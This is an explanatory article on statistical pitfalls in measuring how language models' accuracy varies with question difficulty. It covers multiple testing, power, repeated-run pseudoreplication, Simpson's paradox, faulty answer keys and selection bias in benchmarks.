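A trend test gains its power by testing only for a steady rise or fall, so it can miss a V-shaped or peaked curve. Researchers should choose between a trend test and a chi-square test before they see the curve. If they try both and report the smaller p-value, they will get too many false positives.

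### Many tests, some lucky results

When there is no real difference between two chatbots, a test with a threshold of 0.05 will still find one 1 time in 20. Five chatbots make ten pairs, and ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Pairs that share a chatbot are not independent, which changes the figure somewhat, but false alarms are still a problem. Splitting each comparison by difficulty multiplies the number of tests.

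In the shoulder and elbow data, for example, GPT-4o's accuracy falls steeply across the three bins while CoPilot's stays near 50%, and a test of whether their slopes differ gives p of about 0.03. This pair stands out because it is the most different of the ten pairs, and nobody would have singled it out before seeing the results.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with ten pairs a result needs a p-value below 0.005. Holm's method, which is a little less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by ten, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The difference between GPT-4o and CoPilot does not meet the 0.005 threshold, which is also the first step of Holm's method, so it is not significant under either method.

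Mandujano Reyes compared six models, which made 15 pairs, and argues that claims about which model ranks higher need both this kind of correction and question-by-question pairing. The correction makes real differences harder to detect, and pairing partly offsets this by making the comparisons more precise.

No correction can account for tests that a researcher ran and did not mention. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, describes preregistration as best practice in its joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers who preregister write down their plan before they collect data. For a difficulty split, that plan should name the cut-points, the pairs of models and the test.

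### Why "not significant" does not mean "flat"

*Artificial intelligence in medical education* scored each version of ChatGPT twice on a Korean exam, once on its initial answers and once after asking it again about the questions it had missed.

| | Easy | Difficult | Fall | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5, first answers | 68.0% | 45.8% | 22 points | 0.201 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, after second try | 92.0% | 70.8% | 21 points | 0.074 |
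| ChatGPT 4.0, first answers | 96.0% | 79.2% | 17 points | 0.098 |
| ChatGPT 4.0, after second try | 100.0% | 87.5% | 13 points | 0.110 |

None of the curves looks flat, but none of the falls is statistically significant. A 95% interval for ChatGPT 4.0's first answers runs from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 37, so the data are consistent with either a flat curve or a very steep one. The researchers note that they may have had too few questions. The four rows provide less support than they seem to because they all use the same 49 questions, and the second tries build on the first.

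To show that a curve is flat, researchers need an equivalence test. They first decide how large a change would be too small to matter, say 5 percentage points in either direction, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the change, by convention a 90% interval, falls inside those limits. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in both bins, they need about 1,100 questions per bin to have an 80% chance of passing the test. A hard bin of 20 or 30 questions is therefore far too small to show that difficulty doesn't affect a chatbot's accuracy.

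A bin with few questions can still show a fall in accuracy if the fall is large enough. *Diagnostic performance of four AI tools in pharmacology MCQs* (Al-Rahahleh, Rizik and colleagues, 2025) used 27 easy questions, 47 average ones and only 6 difficult ones. All four chatbots' accuracy still varied significantly with difficulty, because the falls were very large. DeepSeek answered all 27 easy questions correctly but only 1 of the 6 difficult ones.

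Six difficult questions were enough to show that accuracy fell, but not to rank the chatbots on such questions. Microsoft Copilot did best, with three out of six correct, but its lead over DeepSeek was not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.55). Al-Rahahleh and colleagues tested for a fall in each chatbot separately and did not compare the falls between chatbots. Their difficulty labels are also rough, because they are based on the answers of five pharmacists. A question counted as easy only if all five got it right.

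### How many questions a bin needs

Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. At that power and the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of questions needed in each bin is roughly:

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

δ is the change in accuracy that the researchers want to detect, as a fraction. V is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the accuracies in the comparison. The number 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power.

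For a model that truly scores 80% on easy questions and 65% on hard ones, V is 0.16 + 0.2275 = 0.3875 and δ is 0.15, so n is about 135 questions per bin. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 138. With 25 questions per bin, as in the Korean exam, the chance of detecting this drop is about 22%.

Showing that two curves diverge usually takes more questions than showing that one curve falls, because the comparison involves four accuracies and each adds its own sampling error. For example, one model's accuracy might fall from 80% to 65% while another's stays at 80%.

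| What the researchers want to detect | Questions per bin |
|---|---|
| One model falls from 80% to 65% | 138 |
| One model falls from 80% to 75% | 1,094 |
| One model falls from 80% to 65%, another stays at 80%, analysed as if on separate questions | 247 |
| The same, paired by question, with a correlation of 0.3 between the models' scores | 174 |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.5 | 125 |

The last two rows show how much pairing can help. When two models tend to miss the same questions, comparing them question by question removes much of the luck that comes from which questions the researchers picked. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision. The size of the gain depends on how much the models agree, which researchers can estimate from earlier results.

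The example also makes detection look easier than it usually is, because few real models differ so much. If the second model's accuracy dropped half as much as the first's, the two drops would differ by 7.5 points, and the researchers would need roughly four times as many questions. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two total scores takes about 1,000 questions, even with pairing. Detecting a 3-point difference on hard questions takes about that many hard ones.

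Few medical exams have that many questions in each bin. One exception is the set of 1,079 USMLE-style questions on which GPT-4o widened its lead over DeepSeek-R1, which has at least 332 in each bin. The two Japanese exams together have 133 difficult questions, slightly fewer than the number needed to detect a fall in one model's accuracy from 80% to 65%. The multiple sclerosis and shoulder tests have only about a thirtieth of the number needed.

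Researchers who can't write more hard questions can draw more of them from a question bank and fewer easy ones, since equal bins make the best use of a fixed total. They can also put the difficulty index itself into a regression, so that every question helps to estimate the slope. And they can print the counts and an interval beside each percentage, which takes little effort and would have let readers see how uncertain the results were for most of the hard bins in this section.

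*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a planned translation test for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of southern Africa. The test will have 180 hidden items, with about nine for each language feature, such as agreement between nouns and other words. Its designers will rank systems only on the full set. They will publish the scores for each feature with intervals and a warning about small numbers, and use them to find which features a system handles poorly. Similarly, with a hard bin of five questions, a reader will likely learn more from the wrong answers than from comparing percentages.

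## When repeated answers are counted as extra questions

Hard exam questions are scarce, which is a reason to ask the same ones more than once. Zhang and colleagues did this in the ophthalmology comparison that produced a V-shaped curve for GPT-4 and peaks for GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model each of their 300 questions six times, always in a new chat. Three times they simply told the model to choose the best answer, and three times they told it that it was an expert in ophthalmology. That gave 1,800 answers per model and 9,000 in total.

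Those 1,800 answers come from only 300 questions. A model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again, but the study's tests appear to count six wrong answers to the same question as six separate pieces of evidence.

### The published curves

The table gives each model's accuracy at the three levels, with the number of correct answers that each percentage implies.

| Model | Level 2 (204 answers) | Level 3 (1,104 answers) | Level 4 (492 answers) |
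|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 179 (87.7%) | 922 (83.5%) | 398 (80.9%) |
| GPT-o3 | 152 (74.5%) | 907 (82.2%) | 367 (74.6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 136 (66.7%) | 849 (76.9%) | 354 (72.0%) |
| GPT-4 | 164 (80.4%) | 721 (65.3%) | 373 (75.8%) |
| GPT-5 | 151 (74.0%) | 761 (68.9%) | 332 (67.5%) |

The researchers reported DeepSeek-R1's rise from 66.7% to 76.9% as significant (p < 0.01) and attributed it to overthinking on the simpler questions.

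### How the tests counted the answers

The numbers of answers in the table are inferred. They correspond to 34 questions at Level 2, 184 at Level 3 and 82 at Level 4, which is close to a tenth of the question bank at each level, as the sampling plan implies. These bin sizes fit all 15 percentages and all five overall scores. They also show that the percentages pool the repeated answers, because with one answer to each of 34 questions, DeepSeek-R1 could have scored 64.7% (22 right) or 67.6% (23 right), but not 66.7%.

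The published p-values indicate that the tests counted each repeated answer as a separate question. A chi-square test on GPT-5's pooled counts of 151 out of 204, 761 out of 1,104 and 332 out of 492 gives p = 0.231, and the same test for Gemini-3-Flash gives p = 0.083. Both match the published values to three decimal places. If the same percentages had come from 300 questions answered once each, the p-values would have been 0.78 and 0.66.

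GPT-4 scored 70.9% with the plain prompt and 68.9% with the expert one. Counting 900 independent answers for each prompt gives the published p-value of 0.382 for the difference, so this is almost certainly how it was calculated, although the study's item-level data are not public.

### The design effect

Pollsters have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. If everyone in a household votes the same way, six interviews there provide no more information about the country than one. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, attributes the standard correction to Kish's work on survey sampling and the term for the mistake, "pseudoreplication", to Hurlbert.

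The correction is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers to each question. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures how alike the scores of two answers to the same question are. If ρ is 0, a repeated answer is as informative as an answer to a new question, and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, all answers to a question get the same score, so repeats add no information and the design effect is m. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would carry as much information.

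The researchers report an agreement of about 0.90 between DeepSeek-R1's repeated answers. Using this value for ρ gives a design effect of 1 + 5 × 0.90 = 5.5. The 204 answers at Level 2 are then worth about 37 independent answers, and the 1,104 at Level 3 about 201. These figures are only slightly higher than the number of questions at each level, 34 and 184.

A z-score divides a difference by its standard error, and values beyond 1.96 are significant at the usual threshold. DeepSeek-R1's rise is 10.2 points:

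| DeepSeek-R1, Level 2 to Level 3 | Level 2 answers | Level 3 answers | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers treated as independent | 204 | 1,104 | 3.5 points | 2.9 | 0.004 |
| Effective sample size | 37 | 201 | 8.3 points | 1.2 | 0.22 |

The second row gives a 95% interval from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 26. DeepSeek-R1 got the equivalent of about 23 of the 34 Level 2 questions right, and it would have needed 26 to match its Level 3 accuracy. A shortfall of three or four questions is weak evidence of a pattern that needs explaining, though overthinking may well be a real problem for reasoning models.

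The same correction changes the result for the other models. The table divides each model's chi-square statistic by its design effect.

| Model | Reported agreement | Effective sample size | p, all answers independent | p, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 0.966 | 309 | 0.0006 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.904 | 326 | 0.003 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.860 | 340 | 0.083 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | 0.842 | 345 | below 0.0001 | 0.057 |
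| GPT-5 | 0.668 | 415 | 0.231 | 0.71 |

After the adjustment, none of the five models shows a significant effect of difficulty level, though GPT-4 comes close. No significant result therefore supports the researchers' distinction between models whose accuracy varied with difficulty and models whose accuracy stayed stable.

### Why the agreement figure only approximates ρ

The reported agreement statistic is Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often repeated answers match with how often they would match by chance. It differs in several ways from the correlation used in the formula.

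Kappa here is based on which option the model chose, and ρ on whether the answer was right. If a model picks B on one run and C on the next, and both are wrong, the answers count as a disagreement for kappa but have the same score for ρ.

The researchers also measured agreement among the three runs under each prompt. Six answers form 15 pairs, but only six of those pairs share a prompt. The other nine pair answers from different prompts, which may agree less. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, treats prompts and runs as separate sources of variation for this reason. If the correlation were 0.9 within a prompt and 0.7 across prompts, the average would be 0.78 and z would be about 1.3.

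Agreement varied by level. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.91 to 0.95 at Level 3 and 0.82 to 0.90 at Level 4, so one overall figure cannot be exactly right for every bin.

None of this makes the result reliable, because even a ρ of 0.3 would lower z to 1.8, and studies that measured the correlation directly found much higher values. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and estimated correlations of 0.59 to 0.95. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven smaller models judge the same answers ten times. On the main part of their test, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

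More repeats would not have helped much. As the number of runs per question (m) grows, the number of independent answers each question provides approaches 1/ρ. With a ρ of 0.90, a thousand runs of one question would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers.

### GPT-4's fall and rebound

GPT-4's V-shaped curve has stronger statistical support. Its accuracy fell 15.1 points from Level 2 to Level 3 and then rose 10.5 points at Level 4. Treating all answers as independent gives z-scores of 4.8 and 4.4. Adjusting for the design effect lowers them to 2.1 and 1.9 (p = 0.035 and 0.056). Neither p-value meets the threshold of 0.017 set by the Bonferroni correction that the researchers used for three pairs of levels.

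An earlier study also found a fall in accuracy from Level 2 to Level 3. Moshirfar, Altaf and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, put 467 questions from the same publisher, StatPearls, to GPT-4 and took one answer to each. GPT-4 scored 86% at Level 2, 68% at Level 3 and 75% at Level 4. The paper's table lists 278 questions at Level 2, but the levels add up to 467 only if that number is 78. With 78, the fall is still clearly significant (z of about 3.6), but the 7-point rise from Level 3 to Level 4 is not (p of about 0.16). The two studies may share some questions, so they may not be fully independent. Even so, GPT-4 probably does better on StatPearls' Level 2 questions than on its Level 3 ones.

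The largest difference in the newer data is between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. From Level 2 to Level 3, one lost 15 points while the other gained 10. That 25-point difference has an adjusted standard error of about 11 points, which gives p = 0.02, but it is the most extreme of ten possible pairs and is not significant after a Bonferroni correction. Comparing the two models question by question might be more precise, but that requires the item-level data.

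### When the repeats come from different models

Pooling several models' answers to the same questions creates a milder version of the problem. Wojtas and colleagues calculated that the odds of a correct answer were 3.53 times as high on easy questions as on hard ones, with a 95% interval from 2.50 to 4.99. They used 1,200 answers from five chatbots to the same 240 questions. The 205 answers in the hard bin come from only 41 questions.

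For two pairs of chatbots, the paper gives enough detail to calculate the correlation between their scores, which is about 0.5. If the other pairs have the same correlation, the design effect is 3 and the interval widens to roughly 1.9 to 6.4, but the effect of difficulty is still clear. Even if all five chatbots had always been right or wrong together, z would have fallen only from 7.2 to 3.2. The researchers' correlations between human difficulty and chatbot accuracy don't have this problem, because they use one value per question.

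### What repeated runs do measure

Repeats help measure how a model does on a fixed set of questions. If the 34 Level 2 questions and 184 Level 3 questions are the only ones of interest, luck in choosing questions doesn't matter, and the only uncertainty comes from the model's changing answers. DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed its answers, so the standard error of its 10-point rise from Level 2 to Level 3 falls to about 1 point. In NIST's terms, this is strong evidence of a rise in benchmark accuracy but weak evidence that generalized accuracy rose too.

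Counting every answer as independent therefore gives intervals of the wrong width for both purposes. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, these intervals were typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

Repeats also show how stable a model's answers are, which matters to anyone who will ask a question only once. GPT-5's agreement of 0.668 means that about one repeat in four would pick a different option, assuming there are four options and the model chooses each about equally often. For GPT-o3, about one in 40 would. With the plain prompt, GPT-o3 chose the same option all three times on every Level 2 question, so the second and third runs added no information about its accuracy there. About a quarter of those answers were wrong, even though they never changed.

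Repeating questions does little to improve an estimate of a model's accuracy on new questions. In a hypothetical case from Miller, where a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, many repeats would remove up to two thirds of the variance. But real models' results on each question are usually more consistent than that, so repeats help less. On about 80% of the programming problems, a model either succeeded in all five attempts or failed in all five, and unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%. DeepSeek-R1's six answers per question narrow its interval by about 4% compared with a single answer, while doubling the number of questions would narrow it by 29%.

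Some researchers, including Wojtas and colleagues, avoid the variation by setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, close to zero. Miller advises against doing this to gain precision, because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn a question the model would get right 60% of the time into one it always gets right.

### How to analyse repeated answers

The simplest method is to average the answers to each question first. A question that a model gets right four times out of six scores 0.67. The Level 2 bin then has 34 scores, and researchers can calculate the standard error from them in the usual way. They don't need to estimate ρ, because the spread of the averages already reflects it.

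Another method is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. For the Level 2 bin, a program would draw 34 questions at random from the 34, allowing repeats, and keep all six answers to each question drawn. It would then calculate the accuracy and repeat the process thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the accuracy depends on the choice of questions. Drawing single answers from the pool of 204 would again count repeated answers as extra questions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that resamples whole questions this way.

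Researchers who prefer a mixed-effects regression need to extend the version in the section on modelling. Its adjustment for each question is shared by all the models, so it does not capture one model's habit of giving the same answer to that question every time. In R, an additional term does this:

`correct ~ model * difficulty + (1 | item) + (1 | item:model)`

All these methods become less reliable when there are few questions. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that standard errors for grouped data need about 50 groups, but the Level 2 bin has 34. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations with grouped questions that the usual standard errors could fail on small tests, even after a correction for grouping. The exact tests for small bins don't solve this problem if they also count each repeat as a new question.

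### What the StatPearls levels rank

Even a significant rise across these levels would not show that DeepSeek-R1 does better on harder questions. StatPearls' *Ace The Ophthalmology Exam*, the publisher's page for the question bank, calls the levels "Cognitive Difficulty Levels", which runs two ideas together. Moshirfar and colleagues describe what each level tests and report how the site's human users did:

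| Level | Publisher's description | What it tests | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | Recall | 63% |
| 2 | Moderate | Understanding basic facts | 61% |
| 3 | Difficult | Applying knowledge to care | 57% |
| 4 | Expert | Analysis and evaluation | 60% |

People found the four levels about equally hard. The averages are rough, because the number of people who answered each question is unknown, but they don't show difficulty rising steadily. The levels seem to rank questions by the kind of thinking they require, much as Bloom's taxonomy did in the neurology test, where human accuracy also stayed about the same across levels. If so, DeepSeek-R1 did somewhat better at applying facts than at understanding them, and GPT-4 did the reverse.

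Shean, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek-R1-Lite, OpenAi o1 Pro*, tested the same kind of split on 493 ophthalmology questions, about half of them from StatPearls. They asked DeepSeek-R1 each question once. It got roughly 73% of the recall questions right, 71% of those that tested understanding and 74% of those that required applying knowledge. Accuracy therefore rose by 3 points, give or take 9, from understanding to application, which correspond to Levels 2 and 3. The researchers list the single run as a limitation, but their 493 answers give a more precise estimate of accuracy on new questions than the 1,800 in the later study, which are equivalent to about 326 answers to separate questions.

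## What else differs between easy and hard questions

Proper error bars can show that two curves diverge by more than chance, but not why. The StatPearls levels sorted questions mainly by the kind of thinking required, and most other difficulty splits also sort by something besides difficulty. Hard questions may cover different topics from easy ones or contain more mistakes, and either can make two models' curves diverge even when difficulty affects both models equally.

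### Two falls that add up to a rise

Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions on anatomy and pharmacology. Most of the easy questions are on anatomy and most of the hard ones on pharmacology. Model A is better at pharmacology, and model B at anatomy.

| Invented data | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| A on anatomy | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| A on pharmacology | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
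| **A on both** | **66%** | **74%** |
| B on anatomy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| B on pharmacology | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| **B on both** | **84%** | **56%** |

Both models lose 10 points from easy to hard questions within each topic. Yet A's overall accuracy rises by 8 points, B's falls by 28, and the curves cross. A's curve rises only because most of the hard questions are on A's better topic. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

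Researchers can expose the problem by drawing a separate curve for each topic, or by giving the topics equal weight in every bin. With equal weights, both models score 75% on easy questions and 65% on hard ones, so their curves are identical. In a regression, each model needs its own level in each topic:

`correct ~ model * difficulty + model * topic + (1 | item)`

Including an interaction between model and topic shrinks the difference between the models' slopes from 1.8 on the log-odds scale to almost zero. A topic term alone would not help here, because the two topics are equally hard when averaged across the two models. If every easy question were on anatomy and every hard one on pharmacology, no analysis could separate the effect of topic from that of difficulty.

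In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 682 short-answer questions at three levels of complexity. Nearly all the models did best at the middle level. This curve is real, but its shape comes from the mix of tasks, since each level had its own list. The low level included naming the judge who decided a case and saying whether a law exists, the two tasks with the lowest average scores (0.24 and 0.28 out of 1). The middle level included explaining the difference between two legal concepts, the task with the highest average score (0.51). The models were weak at recalling exact facts, and the designers had classed many questions that require such recall as simple.

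Nearly all the models' curves peaked in the middle, but they could easily have diverged if the researchers had allowed internet access. A model that could look up judges and laws would probably have done much better at the low level, and its curve might have fallen steadily while the others peaked.

Some kinds of question also appear to favour particular families of models. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) describes a study of models descended from Llama and Qwen, two families of open models. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions gave one family a large advantage over equally high-scoring models from the other. On two benchmarks where the families nearly tied, grouping the questions by two features revealed gaps of 6 to 11 points in either direction. If features like these are more common in hard questions, the two families' curves will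 diverge.

### Wording, length and images

In *Factors Associated With the Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Kaewboonlert, Poontananggul and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots, all now old, on 282 questions modelled on a Thai medical licensing exam. Twenty-four of the questions had negative wording, such as "not" or "exclude". The researchers fitted a separate regression for each chatbot, with wording, length, the students' difficulty index and two other features as predictors. The regressions therefore estimate the effect of wording among questions of similar difficulty.

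| Chatbot | Odds ratio for negative wording | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.69 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 1.30 | 0.14 |
| Microsoft Bing | 0.46 | 0.18 to 1.22 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.55 | 0.22 to 1.35 | 0.19 |

Negative wording cut Bard's odds of a correct answer by 74%. The estimated odds also fell for the other three chatbots, by 45% to 56%, but those drops were not statistically significant. The largest difference in effect, between Bard and GPT-3.5, was not significant either in a rough test (p of about 0.27). So although the study is good evidence that negative wording hurt Bard, it is weak evidence that Bard was hurt more than the others.

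If the estimates are right, wording could still affect difficulty curves. Suppose two chatbots each get 70% of ordinary questions right, and negative wording affects the first as it did Bard and the second as it did GPT-3.5. If 30% of the hard questions and none of the easy ones have negative wording, but the questions are otherwise equally hard, accuracy falls from easy to hard by about 10 points for the first chatbot and about 4 for the second.

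Question length had a significant effect only on Bard. Each extra word cut Bard's odds of answering correctly by about 2%, so 20 extra words would cut them by roughly a third. One sentence in the paper mistakenly states the reverse. If many of the hard questions contained long patient histories, their length could have lowered Bard's accuracy on them more than the other chatbots'.

The Thai study left out questions with pictures. Alonso Sousa, Bukhari and colleagues (2025) included them when they tested nine chatbots on 250 questions in *Performance of large language models on veterinary undergraduate multiple-choice examinations*. They measured agreement with the answer key using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Grok 3's kappa was 0.75 on text questions and 0.63 on image questions, while ChatGPT 4o's was 0.81 and 0.82. With five options per question, this means Grok 3's accuracy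 fell from about 80% to 70%, while ChatGPT 4o's barely changed. If the easy questions in a test were all text and the hard ones all had images, Grok 3 would lose about 10 points relative to ChatGPT 4o for that reason alone.

The simplest check is to redo the split with text-only questions. To test the effect of wording, researchers can rewrite the negative questions in positive form and ask them again. If the curves then converge, the wording caused the gap.

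### Faulty questions gather at the hard end

When a question's answer key is wrong, test takers who know the right answer lose the mark. The question therefore tends to look hard, whether its difficulty label comes from people's results or from models'.

Selecting questions that models fail can make this much worse. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions*. The organisers kept a proposed question only if leading models failed it, which left about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts. If 3% of the attempts were faulty and models always failed faulty questions, 16% of the remaining questions would have been faulty. Human experts reviewed these, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

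Several groups have since looked for errors:

- The organisers had students from top universities solve a sample of 200 questions, and estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.
- FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, found published evidence against 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. The organisers' own review of biology, chemistry and health questions put the figure at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count.
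- *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong models the most. Suppose that 20% of the questions in a hard bin have a wrong key, that each question has four options, and that models pick at random among the incorrect options when they make a mistake. A model that picks the truly correct option on 90% of the questions will score about 73%, while one that does so on 30% will score about 29%. The strong model loses 17 points and the weak one only about 1, because the weak model makes more mistakes and some of them match the wrong key. This lowers the strong model's curve at the hard end for a reason unrelated to its ability.

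In practice the damage is less regular. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many revisions affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards a score. On text-only items where they had changed the question or the answer, they compared models before and after the repair:

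| Model | Original version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 11 points to 1.5, and GPT-5.2 went from third place to first. Some models may have matched more of the wrong answers because those answers were in their training data. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and repair the faults, which may have biased the repaired answers towards the output models tend to produce.

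Coding tests have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems and uses automated tests to check whether a model has fixed each one. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. A "hard" bin made up of the audited problems would therefore contain more faulty questions than sound ones.

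Careful editing helps but doesn't remove the problem. Experts reviewed the Colombian benchmark in several rounds, but its 305 multiple-choice questions still included some that were unfair to the models. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten hardest, each of which at most one of the 15 models had answered correctly. One had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Two depended on a document that the models weren't given, and another on a court ruling issued after their training. In two more, the correct option was of the "both" or "none" type, which the models tended not to choose. The other four involved ambiguous wording, disputed doctrine or details of a specific case or rule.

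Reviewing the questions that nearly every model fails takes little work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong answer keys among 73 questions, and the researchers corrected them before their analysis. The other flagged questions were truly hard, needed an image or referred to another question. For larger tests, a program can do the first pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes one that searches models' failed attempts for signs of a faulty task.

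Reviewers shouldn't assume that the key is wrong just because the models agree on another answer. On the Colombian questions, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the questions that models got right. If they look only at failures, nearly every correction will raise the models' scores, and wrong keys that the models happened to match will stay in the test.

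### Questions chosen because models failed them

Questions chosen because one model got them wrong are harder for that model than for others, even when every answer key is correct. Suppose models A and B each get 80% of a large set of questions right, and researchers label every question that A missed as hard, then run both models again. If A's scores correlate at 0.9 between its two runs and at 0.5 with B's scores, A will miss more of the hard questions than B.

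| Invented data | Easy (A was right the first time) | Hard (A was wrong the first time) |
|---|---|---|
| A, second run | 98% | 8% |
| B | 90% | 40% |

The models are equally good, but their curves cross and end 32 points apart. Testing A again doesn't solve the problem, because A repeats most of its mistakes.

Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions using several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question requiring an exact answer was kept only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could be kept even if one model answered it correctly. On the finished exam, these four models scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. The organisers acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design, and attribute the few correct answers to lucky guesses and to variation from run to run. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5%, but it was not part of the filter, so its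 narrow lead over o1 is very weak evidence that it is better at hard questions.

Other benchmarks filter their questions using the answers of a panel of models. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the widely used general knowledge test MMLU, dropped questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. Li worked out that under such a rule, a model's answer affects whether a question is dropped only when the other models' answers leave it right at the threshold. The question is then dropped if the model gets it right and kept if the model gets it wrong. A model's own effect on the filter can therefore never raise its score on the remaining questions, provided the same answers are used for filtering and scoring.

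The penalty is small with a large panel. Li simulated panels using stored results, and a model's own vote lowered its score on MMLU by 6.5 points with eight voters and 1.0 point with 64. On a coding benchmark, the penalty fell from 4.1 points with eight voters to 0.4 with 96. When the panel voted on answers to one style of prompt and Li scored answers to another, about a third of the penalty remained.

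On the questions that MMLU-Pro kept from the original test, five of its panel models did 1.7 points worse than Li expected from comparable models. The effect ranged from a loss of 5.4 points for Llama-2-13b to a gain of 1.1 for Yi-6B. Many pairs of models changed order on these questions, but mostly when they scored close to chance or descended from Llama 2, whose family made up four of the panel's eight models. Among 35 models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than in random subsets. Selection by a panel can therefore explain a divergence of a few points, but probably not one of 20.

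A filter based on a single model is riskier. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested such filters on older language models and found that a model's rank never improved when the filter used that same pretrained model.

Difficulty labels based on the tested models' own answers are circular in the same way. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran each of four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required several searches. A question counted as hard if the models' average accuracy on it was below 40%. Each model therefore helped decide how the questions were labeled, and accuracy averaged over the four models had to fall from easy to hard.

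Researchers can avoid this by taking their labels from people or from models outside the comparison, preferably ones not closely related to the tested models. Li found that when four of the eight models on a panel came from one family, other models from that family that were not on the panel lost an average of 0.66 points relative to unrelated models. That loss is small enough to ignore in most difficulty splits.

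### When the scoring bends the curve

Mehta's study also shows how a scoring rule can reverse a result. Mehta compared questions on which a model took nearly the same steps in every run with questions on which its steps varied. Overall, the models were right more often when their steps were consistent. But on the 36 hard questions, three of the four models were right more often when their steps varied.

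| Accuracy on consistent minus inconsistent hard questions | Original score | Word-overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −5.6 points | +8.9 points |
| GPT-5 | +8.9 | +16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.8 | +9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −4.2 | +11.5 |

The original rule accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it, so "Pasek and Paul" failed because the reference was "Pasek & Paul". When the second rule accepted answers that shared enough words with the reference, the reversal disappeared. Each model had only 9 to 20 consistent hard questions, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were right.

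These gaps compare two kinds of question within the hard bin, not questions of different difficulty, but the same fault could easily distort a difficulty curve. The difficulty labels came from the models' scores, so marking right answers wrong also pushed questions into the hard bin. Scoring errors therefore collect there, as wrong answer keys do, and they lower scores most for models whose phrasing differs from the reference. The second rule can also wrongly reject a long answer that contains exactly the right name.

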